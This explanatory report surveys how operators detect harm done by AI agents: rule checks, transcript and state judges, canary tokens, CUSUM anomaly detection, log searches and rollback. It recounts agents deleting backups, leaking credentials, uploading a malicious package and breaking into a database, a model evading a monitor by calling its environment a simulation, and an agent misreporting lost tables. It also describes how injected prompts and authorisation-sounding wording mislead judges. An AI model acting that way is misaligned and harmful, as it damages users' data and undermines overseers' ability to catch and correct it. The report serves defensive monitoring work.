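RAS-Eval evaluates these conditions whenever the agent calls a tool or receives a result. It uses read-only commands that view a file, search for text or list a directory, and it records only what the rules mention to limit overhead. A model checker, a program that tests such formulas automatically, then applies the rules to the resulting series of true and false values. One check took about 0.3 seconds, so checking after every event would take roughly 7 to 11 seconds in an average run, compared with 37 to 104 seconds for the model judges that Fu and colleagues tested.

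Fu and colleagues tested how much the intermediate observations contributed by applying the same rules to the same 800 attack runs with less evidence. The table gives the share of runs in which each version found a violation.

| Where the attack was hidden | Observation throughout | Tool calls and final state | Tool calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that a tool returned | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
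| A tool's description | 90.5% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Code in an add-on skill | 94.5% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Code inside a tool | 100% | 96.5% | 0% |
| All runs | 93.8% | 73.9% | 47.0% |

Fu and colleagues also report how many verdicts changed, and these figures imply that the final-state version missed 178 of the 750 violations that the full version found. Of those misses, 149 came from attacks hidden in skills. The final-state version also reported violations in 19 runs where the full version found none. In the first two rows, the missed and added violations almost cancel out, so most of the disagreement doesn't show in the totals.

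These numbers show that a final check can miss short-lived violations, but they aren't an estimate of how common such violations are. An automated attacker had refined the attacks until they broke the rules, and the full version of RAS-Eval is itself the standard of comparison. The rules have some outside support. Fu and colleagues had a model write security rules for AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark with its own hand-written checks. The new rules agreed with those checks on 95.2% of security verdicts and found 91.6% of the violations the checks reported.

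Observing the environment during a run can also miss changes. RAS-Eval checks the environment only when a tool call starts or finishes, so it would miss a directory that a script creates and deletes within a single call. To catch that, the operator needs a recorder that reports each file change as it happens, such as the operating-system tracing described earlier or the file-change recording in *AgentCanary*.

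An operator who took no snapshots during a run may be able to recover some of the missing evidence. RAS-Eval can repeat the recorded tool calls in a container, without rerunning the model, and observe the environment after each one. This doesn't always reproduce the original run, because some tools return different results each time. It also works only with simulated services, since repeating a payment call to a real bank would send the money again.

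### Changes that no rule anticipated

Fixed checks are fast and consistent. When Fu and colleagues reworded or condensed transcripts in four ways without changing what the agents had done, RAS-Eval's verdicts stayed the same, while a model judging the same runs changed 25% of its security verdicts under at least one alteration. But a fixed check finds only the harm its author thought of. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover only the forbidden effects of each planned attack, not risky behaviour in general.

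The hosting company could easily make this mistake. After losing the order database in March, it might have written a check that every backup of that database still existed. That check would have passed on the day in April when the agent shortened the retention rule, because all the backups were still there. The full comparison showed the new rule even though nobody had predicted that an agent would change it.

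An operator can also list the permitted changes, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does, so that any other change raises an alarm. Leaving a legitimate change off this list causes a false alarm, which for most operators is less serious than the damage they would miss by leaving a harmful change off a list of forbidden ones. This may no longer hold once there are so many false alarms that nobody reads them.

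The number of false alarms to expect depends on the job. The April task permits 40 deletions, and a script can quickly compare those with the list. A coding agent that installs software and compiles a program may change thousands of files, and no one could list them all beforehand. For that agent, the operator could permit any change inside the project's own directory and examine every change to permissions, scheduled jobs and security settings, which ordinary programming seldom needs to change. The operator could then add fixed checks for the few things it must not lose.

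Neither kind of list helps if the change happens outside the snapshot. If the company keeps second copies of its backups in another data centre and the snapshot script covers only the first copies, an agent could delete the second copies and the comparison would show no difference. The operator can reduce this risk by choosing what to include in the snapshot based on the agent's permissions instead of its task, since the task shows only where the agent is supposed to work.

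### Effects that leave nothing to compare

Some harmful actions don't change anything that the operator can record. For example, if an agent reads a confidential customer list and sends it to an outside service, comparing the files before and after the run will show no difference, although a network log may show the transfer.

A sent email leaves a copy in the sender's mailbox unless the agent deletes it. That copy shows what was sent, but not whether the recipient opened, forwarded or acted on the message.

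Researchers solve this problem in tests by controlling both ends of the exchange. Feng and colleagues run their own mail, messaging and payment servers, so each message or transfer leaves a record that the checking program can query. Fu and colleagues simulate banks and hotels with local files, and run a server that receives whatever the agents leak. These setups make outgoing effects measurable, but the simulated recipients don't react as real ones might, such as by paying a false invoice or passing on a leaked document.

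In normal use, the operator can't read the recipient's records, but it can log every outgoing message at its own mail server, outside the agent's control, and include the log in the comparison. The comparison would then show an unexpected email even if the agent had deleted it from the sent folder.

Even inside the operator's own systems, the second snapshot can be taken too early. If the hosting company's script hadn't recorded the retention rule, the problem would have gone unnoticed until someone compared the lists again after the nightly clean-up.

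## Does reading the transcript or inspecting the environment find more harm?

An operator can ask a language model whether a run did harm. The model can act as a transcript judge, which reads the record of the run, or as a state judge, which inspects the environment afterwards with read-only tools. Unlike a fixed check, either judge can recognise harm that nobody specified in advance.

Setia and colleagues compared the two methods on 127 real harms. The state judge found 78%, the transcript judge found 60%, and together they found 86%. But the state judge also raised more than twice as many false alarms, and its lead disappeared on the one set of runs that people had labelled.

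### Same model, different evidence

The transcript judge received the task instruction, every tool call and the agent's final message, and gave its verdict in a single reply. The state judge worked out what harm might look like in the environment and then searched for it, without seeing any of the agent's calls or messages. A third judge had both the transcript and the tools for inspecting the environment. All three ran on versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the same definition of harm and the same reasoning setting.

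The runs came from three collections. Two use test environments from DecodingTrust, a platform for attacking AI agents under controlled conditions. In 45 runs, an agent with command-line access took actions such as copying private files or recording keystrokes. In 75 runs, an agent used a web browser that held saved passwords and payment cards. Setia and colleagues rewrote many of these tasks so that the same harm happened by a different route, for example with the stolen file in another folder. The third collection, OS-Harm, has 150 recorded runs of an agent operating a desktop computer.

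To establish what had happened in the DecodingTrust runs, the researchers used a separate checker with administrator access, which none of the judges had. It decoded any stolen file the agent had encoded and searched every place in the browser where data could be stored. For OS-Harm, the researchers used labels that human annotators had assigned by reading the transcripts.

Some of the state judge's advantage may come from doing more work, since it made about 24 tool calls per OS-Harm run while the transcript judge answered in one go. On OS-Harm, the state judge also had no live machine to inspect, so it read the starting files and recordings of the screens the agent saw. Those screens are arguably part of the transcript, so the OS-Harm experiment compares the agent's reasoning and code with what was on its screen.

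### What each judge caught

| | Command line | Browser | OS-Harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real harms | 44 | 22 | 61 | 127 |
| Caught by both judges | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
| State judge only | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Transcript judge only | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Recall, transcript judge | 68% | 23% | 67% | 60% |
| Recall, state judge | 89% | 95% | 64% | 78% |
| Recall, either | 93% | 95% | 77% | 86% |

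The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Without the 22 browser harms, the state judge's lead shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 7.

Transcripts are least informative in the browser, because clicks don't show their effects the way shell commands usually do. In one run, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The transcript recorded that the agent had saved a card, but not that the user's card was gone. The state judge could detect this from the saved cards.

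In the command-line tasks, the transcript judge often had evidence of the harm but treated it as acceptable. Each judge was right on seven of the eight tasks in their original versions. When the researchers changed only the folder that the agent copied files to, the transcript judge caught four of eight harms and the state judge caught all eight. The transcript showed the copy command in both versions, so a better judge could have caught these harms from the transcript alone, which isn't true of the decoy card.

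On OS-Harm, the transcript judge caught 41 harms and the state judge caught 39. They are practically tied, since the transcript judge's own F1 score varied from 0.65 on one half of OS-Harm to 0.86 on the other. The transcript judge looks better when false alarms are also counted. It was right about 17 of the 24 runs on which the judges disagreed.

Few of these harms were accidents. The DecodingTrust tasks are attacks, and most of the harmful OS-Harm runs involve either a malicious user or instructions planted in something the agent reads. Only eight of the 61 harmful OS-Harm runs fall under "model misbehaviour", where the user means well and the agent makes a mistake. The transcript judge caught four of those and the state judge three. An operator worried about deleted backups would care most about this category, but eight runs are too few to tell us much about it.

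### False alarms and cost

On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the transcript judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge raised 14. Flagging every run that either judge flagged produced 15 false alarms. Across all OS-Harm runs, adding the state judge to the transcript judge produced 15 more alarms, of which 6 were correct and 9 were false.

That ratio would be worse in normal use, where most runs are harmless. If an operator had 1,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, and the judges performed as they did on OS-Harm, the transcript judge would find about 7 of the harmful runs and raise about 69 false alarms. Flagging a run when either judge calls it harmful would find about 8 and raise about 173. Finding one more harmful run may be worth about a hundred more false alarms for an agent that moves money, but that is hard to justify for one that summarises documents.

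The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because annotators who labelled runs from transcripts could have missed some harm that the state judge found. Setia and colleagues also think, but haven't tested, that they could reduce false alarms by making the judge tie every claim to a specific file or record and abstain when it can't.

Neither judge raised a false alarm on the 53 harmless browser runs, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of them. In 18 of those 26, it got stuck repeating the same query. It may be hard for a model to stop searching when there is no harm to find.

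The state judge took about two and a half minutes per OS-Harm run and cost 3.6 cents with DeepSeek's model or 51 cents with GPT-4.1. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 on half of the collection. Setia and colleagues give no cost for the transcript judge, which made one model call. A company with 1,000 runs a day would pay about $36 to $507 a day for state judging alone, depending on the model.

Setia and colleagues don't recommend the state judge as a live monitor, because it is expensive and its verdicts vary between runs. They suggest running it once over a large set of test tasks and turning the harms it finds into fixed checks. These could add a lot to the benchmark's own fixed checks, which had found only 8 of the 44 command-line harms, mostly because the rewritten tasks moved the harm to places those checks didn't cover.

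### One judge with both sources, or two verdicts?

A single judge given both the transcript and the tools caught 102 of the 127 harms, three more than the state judge but seven fewer than the two separate verdicts combined. The gap was one harm in each DecodingTrust collection and five on OS-Harm. The single judge also raised nearly as many false alarms on OS-Harm, 14 compared with 15.

Setia and colleagues think this happens because a judge that has an account of the run stops checking. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, with the same budget, the state judge made 24.1 tool calls per run and the judge with both sources made 12.6. Of those calls, 18.5 and 7.4 respectively gathered evidence. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the judge that also had the transcript cleared the agent.

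The drop in effort is far too consistent to be chance, but it is less clear whether it hurt detection. On OS-Harm, the judge with both sources caught three more harms than the state judge with half as many calls, so some of the calls it skipped were probably unnecessary.

There's a simpler explanation for why two verdicts beat one, which is that a second opinion catches things the first one missed, whatever it is based on. The published counts for OS-Harm allow a rough test. Flagging a run when either of two judges objects would catch the following number of the 61 harms:

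| Pair of judges | Harms caught |
|---|---|
| Transcript judge and state judge | 47 |
| State judge and judge with both sources | 46 |
| Transcript judge and judge with both sources | 45 |

The choice of pair makes little difference. Setia and colleagues didn't repeat any verdicts, so their study lacks a control in which a transcript judge reads every run twice. A second reading might have closed much of the gap on OS-Harm, but it probably wouldn't have closed the gap in the browser, where the transcript judge caught 5 harms and the state judge caught 21.

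Separate verdicts also miss harms that a judge can recognise only by seeing both sources. The judge with both sources caught two of the three command-line harms that both separate judges missed. One was the case mentioned earlier in which the state judge couldn't recognise a deletion, but the transcript contained the deletion command.

Keeping the verdicts separate also helps a human reviewer decide which runs to check, since those on which the judges disagree are a good place to start. Of the 24 disputed OS-Harm runs, 14 were harmful and 10 were false alarms. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a run is safe, though, because 14 of the 85 runs that both judges cleared were harmful.

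### Requests that sound authorised

Setia and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the instructions could change a verdict when the harm stayed the same. They wrote five versions of the instructions for each of two command-line tasks and ran each version three times. The harmful command and its result were identical in all 30 runs.

The transcript judge caught four of six harms when the instructions asked for a short report confirming that the operation had gone as specified. It caught one of six when the instructions also described the work as an authorised procedure in an isolated lab. The state judge caught all six with every version of the wording, and so did the judge that saw both the transcript and the state.

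The fall from four to one is not statistically significant ($p = 0.24$). On one task, the transcript judge went from catching three out of three to catching none, but that still gives only $p = 0.10$, the lowest value the test can produce with three runs on each side. The judge caught 4, 3, 2, 4 and 1 across the five versions, which looks fairly noisy. Asking the agent for a longer account of its work, without the claim of authorisation, made no clear difference.

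The judge's stated reasons suggest the same thing. In 27 of its 31 misses on the DecodingTrust runs, the judge used language about authorisation, instructions or routine work. Phrases like "as instructed" appeared in 52% of the misses and 3% of the correct detections. These figures come from a keyword count, and nobody checked by hand whether the phrases reflected what drove the verdicts.

If the effect is real, it complicates the main result, because Setia and colleagues kept wording in the DecodingTrust instructions that was designed to stop the agent from refusing. That wording may have misled the transcript judge too, so its recall of 68% and 23% on these runs may understate its recall on ordinary ones. But ordinary instructions can also make harm look justified. For example, a judge that reads "cut our cloud storage costs" may regard 60 deletions as routine.

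### Comparisons with fixed rules

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) compared a transcript judge with fixed rules about the environment instead of a second model. It tested seven models on 356 tasks with real files, websites and simulated colleagues. GPT-4.1 judged the transcript, and a script written for each task checked the final state of the environment. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates it reports are a poor guide to current systems.

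In 5.7% of tasks for GPT-4o and 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 rated a run safe even though the script had found damage. The other models fell between these two. Many of these cases involved credentials or security settings. These figures exclude runs that GPT-4.1 rated unsafe but the script did not, which were probably more common for most of the models. Among o3-mini's runs that reached the risky part of the task, GPT-4.1 rated 73% unsafe, while the scripts flagged 32%. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the scripts can't detect a failed attempt or an abusive message.

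For Claude Sonnet 4, reading the transcript and inspecting the environment gave the same unsafe rate, 49.06%, even though the two methods disagreed about individual runs more often than for any other model. An operator who validates a judge by comparing totals could easily miss this disagreement.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also had two experts label 100 of GPT-4o's transcripts. The experts labeled 72% of them unsafe, compared with only 36% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 tended to miss cases where the agent carried out a harmful request without openly agreeing to it, and it often mistook a tool error for the failure of the whole task. The experts also worked from transcripts, so most of these misses were errors in reading them. GPT-4.1 is an old judge, and newer models would presumably do better.

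*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a combination of rules and a model on 204 recorded phone runs, half of them unsafe. The rules flag changes in a fingerprint of the phone's file records and search the screen text for things like card numbers. The model looks at screenshots. The system flags a run if either the rules or the model detects a problem.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, adding the rules raised accuracy from 60.2% to 71.7%. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 60.8% while the F1 score rose from 56.0% to 66.1%. Those scores imply that the rules helped GPT-4o catch 78 of the 102 unsafe runs instead of 51, and also made it flag 56 safe runs instead of 29. It gained 27 correct alarms and 27 false ones. The higher F1 score sounds like progress, but flagging every single run would have scored 66.7%, because for a collection in which a share $\pi$ of runs is harmful,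 that policy gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

*SABER* also flags harm if either its rules or a model finds it. The rules check both the agent's commands and the changes to the workspace. The model then looks for harm that the rules can't express, such as several harmless steps that add up to a leak, but it can't overrule them. Because the rules combine commands and workspace changes, *SABER*'s results can't show how much each source contributes. The same is true of *OS-Sentinel*, whose rules check screen text.

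Setia and colleagues point out that three groups with different tools all came to flag a run when either the transcript or the environment shows harm. If they mean this as evidence that the rule works well, I would give it less weight than they do. Such a rule always catches at least as much harm as either source alone, and the GPT-4o result shows that this advantage can be worth little once false alarms are counted.

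### Harms that need the transcript

Of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught, eight were OS-Harm runs in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. Three of those instructions were planted in material the agent read. GPT-4.1 did especially poorly on planted instructions as a state judge, catching one of six cases. It caught five as a transcript judge and all six with both sources.

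One of the other two may not have been a harm. The checker found suspicious entries in a file that controls where network traffic goes, but they seem to have been there before the agent started. A snapshot from before the run would have shown whether they were.

Failed attempts also belong in this group, because they leave no damage for a state judge to find. OS-Harm instructs its judge to count clear progress towards an unsafe goal as unsafe even if the agent never reaches it, which helps explain why the transcript judge performed competitively on that benchmark. A benchmark that counted only completed damage would understate how useful the transcript is.

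The transcript can also show whether the agent understood what it had done. In one *SABER* task, the user asks the agent to test a database migration script that secretly deletes two tables. GPT-5.4 and Ling-flash-2.0 both ran it and lost the tables. GPT-5.4 then inspected the script, recognised the data loss and stopped. Ling-flash-2.0 ran the script again and concluded that nobody had set the tables up yet. A state judge would find the same two tables missing in both cases, but GPT-5.4's operator could learn of the loss from the agent's report, while Ling-flash-2.0's operator would get a misleading explanation. Across 9,308 runs, *SABER* recorded only 103 in which the agent recognised the danger after doing harm, and 2,043 in which it did harm, failed to finish the task and never raised a safety concern.

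## How can harm that surfaces days or weeks later be caught?

An inspection soon after a run, whether by a script or a model, can't find damage that hasn't happened yet. An operator can catch some of that damage by inspecting the environment again later, planting markers that raise an alarm when used, watching for unusual network and account activity, or searching old logs after learning of a new warning sign. Each method takes time, and some harm becomes permanent in the meantime.

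### Checking again after the run

For repeated checks, the operator saves a list of what the run changed and inspects the same items on later dates. It then has to decide when to stop. Suppose each latent harm has the same small chance of surfacing on any given day, however long it has been hidden. If the average delay is $m$ days, that chance is about $1/m$ a day. The share of harms still hidden after $W$ days is then about $(1-1/m)^W$, which is close to $e^{-W/m}$. Checks that continue until day $W$ can therefore find a share

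$$F(W) = 1 - e^{-W/m}.$$

With an average delay of 30 days, 21% of harms surface within 7 days, 63% within 30 and 95% within 90. An operator who stops checking after 30 days misses more than a third of them.

The checks also have to recognise the harm. Setia and colleagues' state judge found 78% of the harms in their test. A check with the same detection rate would find about half of all latent harms by day 30, since 0.78 × 0.63 is about 0.49.

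The exponential distribution is an assumption, and the 30-day average is invented. The 2026 incidents provide only individual delays, from about three days at the AI Security Institute to about seven months for one run at Anthropic. The shape of the distribution also matters. If half of all harms had an average delay of 5 days and the other half 55, the overall average would still be 30 days, but 44% would surface in the first week instead of 21%, and 90% by day 90 instead of 95%.

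An operator that estimates $m$ from its own records will probably get too low a number, because it never sees the harms that surface after it stops checking. If the true average delay is 30 days and the operator follows every run for 30 days, the harms it sees will have an average delay of about 12.5 days. If it puts 12.5 into the formula, it will conclude that its checks catch 91% of harms, when they catch 63%.

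Sometimes the operator knows which event will trigger the harm and can time checks around it instead of relying on averages. If an agent has changed a backup rule, the operator should check before the next nightly clean-up and again just after it. If the agent has changed a billing script, the operator should check after the next invoices go out.

What the operator checks matters as much as when they check it. Recounting the backups would not have helped the company that hosts the online shop, but a weekly test that tried to restore each client's database would have failed within seven days. The shop's live disk was still working then, so the company could have made a new backup without losing any data.

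A test like this can reveal a latent effect before anything triggers it, and the formula also gives the share of harms for which the test comes too late. If harms take 30 days to surface on average, a test on day 7 comes too late for 21% of them.

Later checks also pick up more changes made by other people and programs. The operator can limit the check to items the agent touched during the run, but will then miss damage elsewhere, such as a program that stopped working because the agent moved a file it needed.

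### Planted markers

A canary token is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The operator creates a value that appears nowhere else, such as a password for an account with no owner or an email address for a customer who doesn't exist, then places it among real ones and records where. The operator also sets up an alert for any use of the value. The login system sends the alert if anyone tries the fake password, and a monitored mailbox sends it if anyone emails the fake customer.

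Planting a fake customer with a monitored email address in a customer list suits late harm well because the operator doesn't have to guess when to look. A stolen list might change hands for months before somebody sends fraudulent emails to the people on it, but the monitored address receives those emails when the real customers do.

Some markers are plain strings that don't trigger anything, so the operator has to search for them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted such strings in their tests of agents with memory, then searched the agent's reply, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. They covered all three because an agent can leave a credential out of its reply and still write it to a file. An exact search misses encoded or partial copies. Encoding is less of a problem with a fake password, because a thief must decode it before trying to log in.

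The chance of catching a leak depends on how much data the agent takes. If $c$ of $N$ customer records are fake and an agent leaks $n$ records at random, the chance that at least one of them is fake is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 records are fakes planted as canary tokens, a leak of 100 records has a 65% chance of including at least one. The chance falls to about 10% for a leak of 10 records and 1% for a single record. Even when a fake is included, the leak is detected only if somebody uses that record. Canary tokens are therefore much better at detecting bulk theft than at detecting a single confidential document that an agent attaches to the wrong email.

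The owner of an outside system can also plant fake credentials that trigger an alert when used. According to Anthropic, one of the 15 computers that installed Claude's malicious package leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to get into a security company's database. A fake credential stored beside the real ones might have alerted the company if Claude had tried it.

An alarm should go off when a marker is used rather than when it is read, since backup software and virus scanners read everything. If each agent's workspace has its own marker, the alarm also shows which workspace the data came from. But a marker can't reveal a deletion or a changed setting, so it would not have alerted the online shop, whose backups the agent deleted without opening.

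### Watching for unusual activity

Operators usually keep records of how much data each machine sends, what each account does, and how much storage or computing time it uses. Anomaly detection compares new readings with the usual level. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single reading passes a limit. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector also catches a series of smaller excesses. E. S. Page introduced the method in a 1954 paper.

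Let $x_t$ be the reading on day $t$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of ordinary readings. The detector computes

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

starting from $S_0 = 0$, and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary variation from building up.

Suppose a machine that runs agents sends an average of 100 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 20 MB. The operator sets $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$. On day 4, an agent starts sending extra data.

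| Day | Data sent | $z_t$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 MB | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 MB | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 105 MB | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 130 MB | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 135 MB | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 125 MB | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 140 MB | 2.00 | 4.50 (alarm) |

A rule that triggers only when a reading reaches 160 MB, three standard deviations above the mean, would raise no alarm all week. The CUSUM detector raises one on day 7, after 130 MB of extra traffic.

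The sum resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that without this reset, quiet periods would push the sum far down and it would need time to climb back after a change. The reset also helps date the change. The usual rule, described in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), is to assume that the change began at the last reset. In the example, the sum was last at zero on day 3, so an investigator would start with the runs active on day 4.

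A date is useful because it is hard to assign blame from the records of a failed run alone. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM alarms to agents, cites earlier work that used such records to identify the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the step at fault 14.2% of the time.

An agent that sends only a little each day is much harder to catch. An extra 2 MB a day is 0.1 standard deviations, and the detector subtracts 0.5, so the sum tends to fall by 0.4 a day and keeps returning to zero. Random variation will push it over the threshold eventually, but that would also happen on a machine with no leak. If readings are independent and normally distributed, with a mean $\delta$ standard deviations above the usual level, a standard approximation for the average number of days until an alarm is

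$$A(\delta) \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k, \quad b = h + 1.166.$$

With the same settings as before, this gives the following times.

| Extra traffic per day | What the detector watches | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | One machine | About 340 days (a false alarm) |
| 40 MB from one machine | That machine | About 3 days |
| 2 MB from one machine | That machine | About 180 days |
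| 2 MB from each of 20 machines | The total for all 20 | About 32 days |

The second and fourth rows describe the same leak of 40 MB a day. An operator that watches the 20 machines separately should expect a false alarm about every 17 days. With the leak, an alarm would come about every 9 days, a difference that a busy security team could easily overlook. Watching the machines' total traffic is better, although more than a gigabyte has leaked by the time the alarm sounds. It also works only if the machines' ordinary traffic varies independently. If all 20 get busy on the same days, the wait for an alarm goes back up to about 180 days.

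Lowering $k$ makes the detector more sensitive to slow leaks but produces more false alarms, unless the operator also raises $h$, which lengthens the wait. *Trivium* (2026) states that, for a detectable change, the expected delay is inversely proportional to the separation between the readings before and after the change. For normally distributed readings, a natural measure of that separation is proportional to $\delta^2$, so a leak a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as long to detect. This relation assumes that the sum rises after the change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that existing analyses of badly tuned CUSUM detectors mostly make the same assumption, which excludes the 2 MB leak.

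These methods also require knowing what is normal. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classic detectors need a known or simple distribution of ordinary readings, which is often unrealistic for generative AI systems. For example, an agent might compile software one day and answer email the next, so it has no typical day. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors may need to judge each reading by what came before it. It also lists changes to the model, its tools and its users' feedback as sources of drift, so a routine model upgrade could set off the same alarm as a leak.

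The baseline may already contain the problem. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the quality of long conversations began to decline at the first turn, so the detectors had no healthy period to learn from. The best configuration detected only 6.7% of the changes. In a second test, the researchers removed this early decline and tuned a CUSUM detector on one model. When they applied it to two others, it caught 6 of 18 declining conversations with one and 1 of 18 with the other. These results concern conversations instead of network traffic, but an operator could have the same problem if its agents have leaked data since it installed them.

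An anomaly detector can also raise a correct alarm that someone then dismisses. Suppose the storage credential in the online shop's case normally deletes about 5 backups a day, with a standard deviation of 3. Sixty deletions in an afternoon are about 18 standard deviations above the mean, so any detector would raise an alarm. But somebody had just told an agent to cut storage costs. The person who answered the alarm might well have seen that instruction, decided it explained the deletions and dismissed the alarm.

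### Searching old logs for a new warning sign

Sometimes an operator learns which sign to look for only from another organisation's incident. The operator can then write a query for that sign, collect every log that might contain it, run a quick filter over all of them and examine the remaining logs more closely. Anthropic found its incidents this way after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

Before then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic identified six harmful runs among the 141,006 covered by the July search. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

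Searching everything produces too many false alarms. If a filter caught all six harmful runs and wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 1,416 runs, of which only 6 (0.4%) would be harmful. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 236 hours.

A second stage changes this a lot. It is easiest to follow in odds. If a filter has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

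$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{f}.$$

The starting odds are 6 to 141,000, or 1 to 23,500. A filter with perfect recall and a 1% false-alarm rate multiplies them by 100, and a second filter just as good multiplies them by 100 again.

| | Runs remaining | Harmful runs | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| After the first filter | 1,416 | 6 | 0.4% |
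| After the second filter | About 20 | 6 | 30% |

A person can read 20 transcripts in an afternoon. If the second filter has a recall of 80%, it discards about one of the six harmful runs, so the operator might want to read a random sample of the runs it rejected.

The calculation assumes that the two filters make different mistakes, but two models that read the same transcript may be wrong about the same runs. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on its own incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions by Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

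However, removing the reasoning from every transcript wouldn't be a good rule. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't noticed it and written about it. It seems better to check each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and to examine any run flagged in either check.

A filter also can't find harm in logs it was never given. Anthropic had used an AI agent to gather the transcripts for its July search, and the agent missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found the missing runs in August while preparing material for METR, and one contained a fourth incident, from January. This brought the total to seven harmful runs and the longest delay before discovery to about seven months. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, would no longer have had the January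 transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed all of these. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have had about 92,000 transcripts to read, so a search of this size needs a far more precise second stage or a third stage.

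The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a search that misses about half of all incidents could still have found all four. A search that finds each incident with probability $r$ finds all four with probability $r^4$, which is still 5% when $r$ is 0.47. The four also came from the same partner's test environments, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would find other kinds of harm.

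Raw transcripts can be useful even when other records fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that kept the filters from blocking dangerous requests or logging what they flagged. Anthropic had to run a model over every message people sent during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. That case concerned possible misuse by people, but an operator whose agent monitor had failed to log its alarms would have to review its transcripts in the same way.

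### How late is too late?

Finding harm is most useful while someone can still remedy or limit it. An operator can undo some effects by restoring the earlier state and offset others with a new action, such as a refund. For the rest, the operator can only warn people and limit further harm.

| Effect | Remedy | When the remedy stops working fully |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened backup retention rule | Undo it by restoring the old value | At the next clean-up |
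| Deleted file | Undo it from a snapshot | When the snapshot expires |
| Wrong entries in a database | Compensate by writing back the old values | When other people have acted on the wrong ones |
| Leaked password | Compensate by replacing it | When somebody uses it |
| Email with private information | Neither | When it reaches the recipient |

Effects can move down this list while the operator investigates. After its incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there, but other agents in the exercise had already found and reused some of the accounts and files. By the time PyPI removed Claude's package, 15 systems had already run it.

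The software around the agent can hold outward actions, such as emails, payments or uploads, in a queue and release them after a delay or a check. The operator can cancel an action only before its release. A fixed delay helps little with slow harm, because a one-day hold covers only 3% of harms if they take 30 days to surface on average. The delay mainly gives a fast check time to run.

Anthropic now uses a check of this sort in its evaluations. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

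A check can still miss the harm. Anthropic also tested the classifier that screens actions in its coding tool, Claude Code. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

*Planarian* lets a user, or the agent itself, return to an earlier state after an action has taken effect. It saves "statepoints", each of which covers the agent's files, its running programs and its changes to outside services at one moment. To reduce overhead, it saves only what has changed since the last statepoint. The user or agent can return to any statepoint, and the agent keeps its memory of what went wrong so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

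Outside services are difficult to roll back because most of them don't let customers restore an earlier state. Planarian puts a proxy between the agent and the service. When the agent changes a database, the proxy saves the rows that the change will affect, makes the change, and records which rows were affected. All three steps happen in one transaction, so either all of them succeed or none does. To roll back, the proxy undoes the changes in reverse order, restoring old values and deleting rows that the agent added. It rejects any request that it can't reverse.

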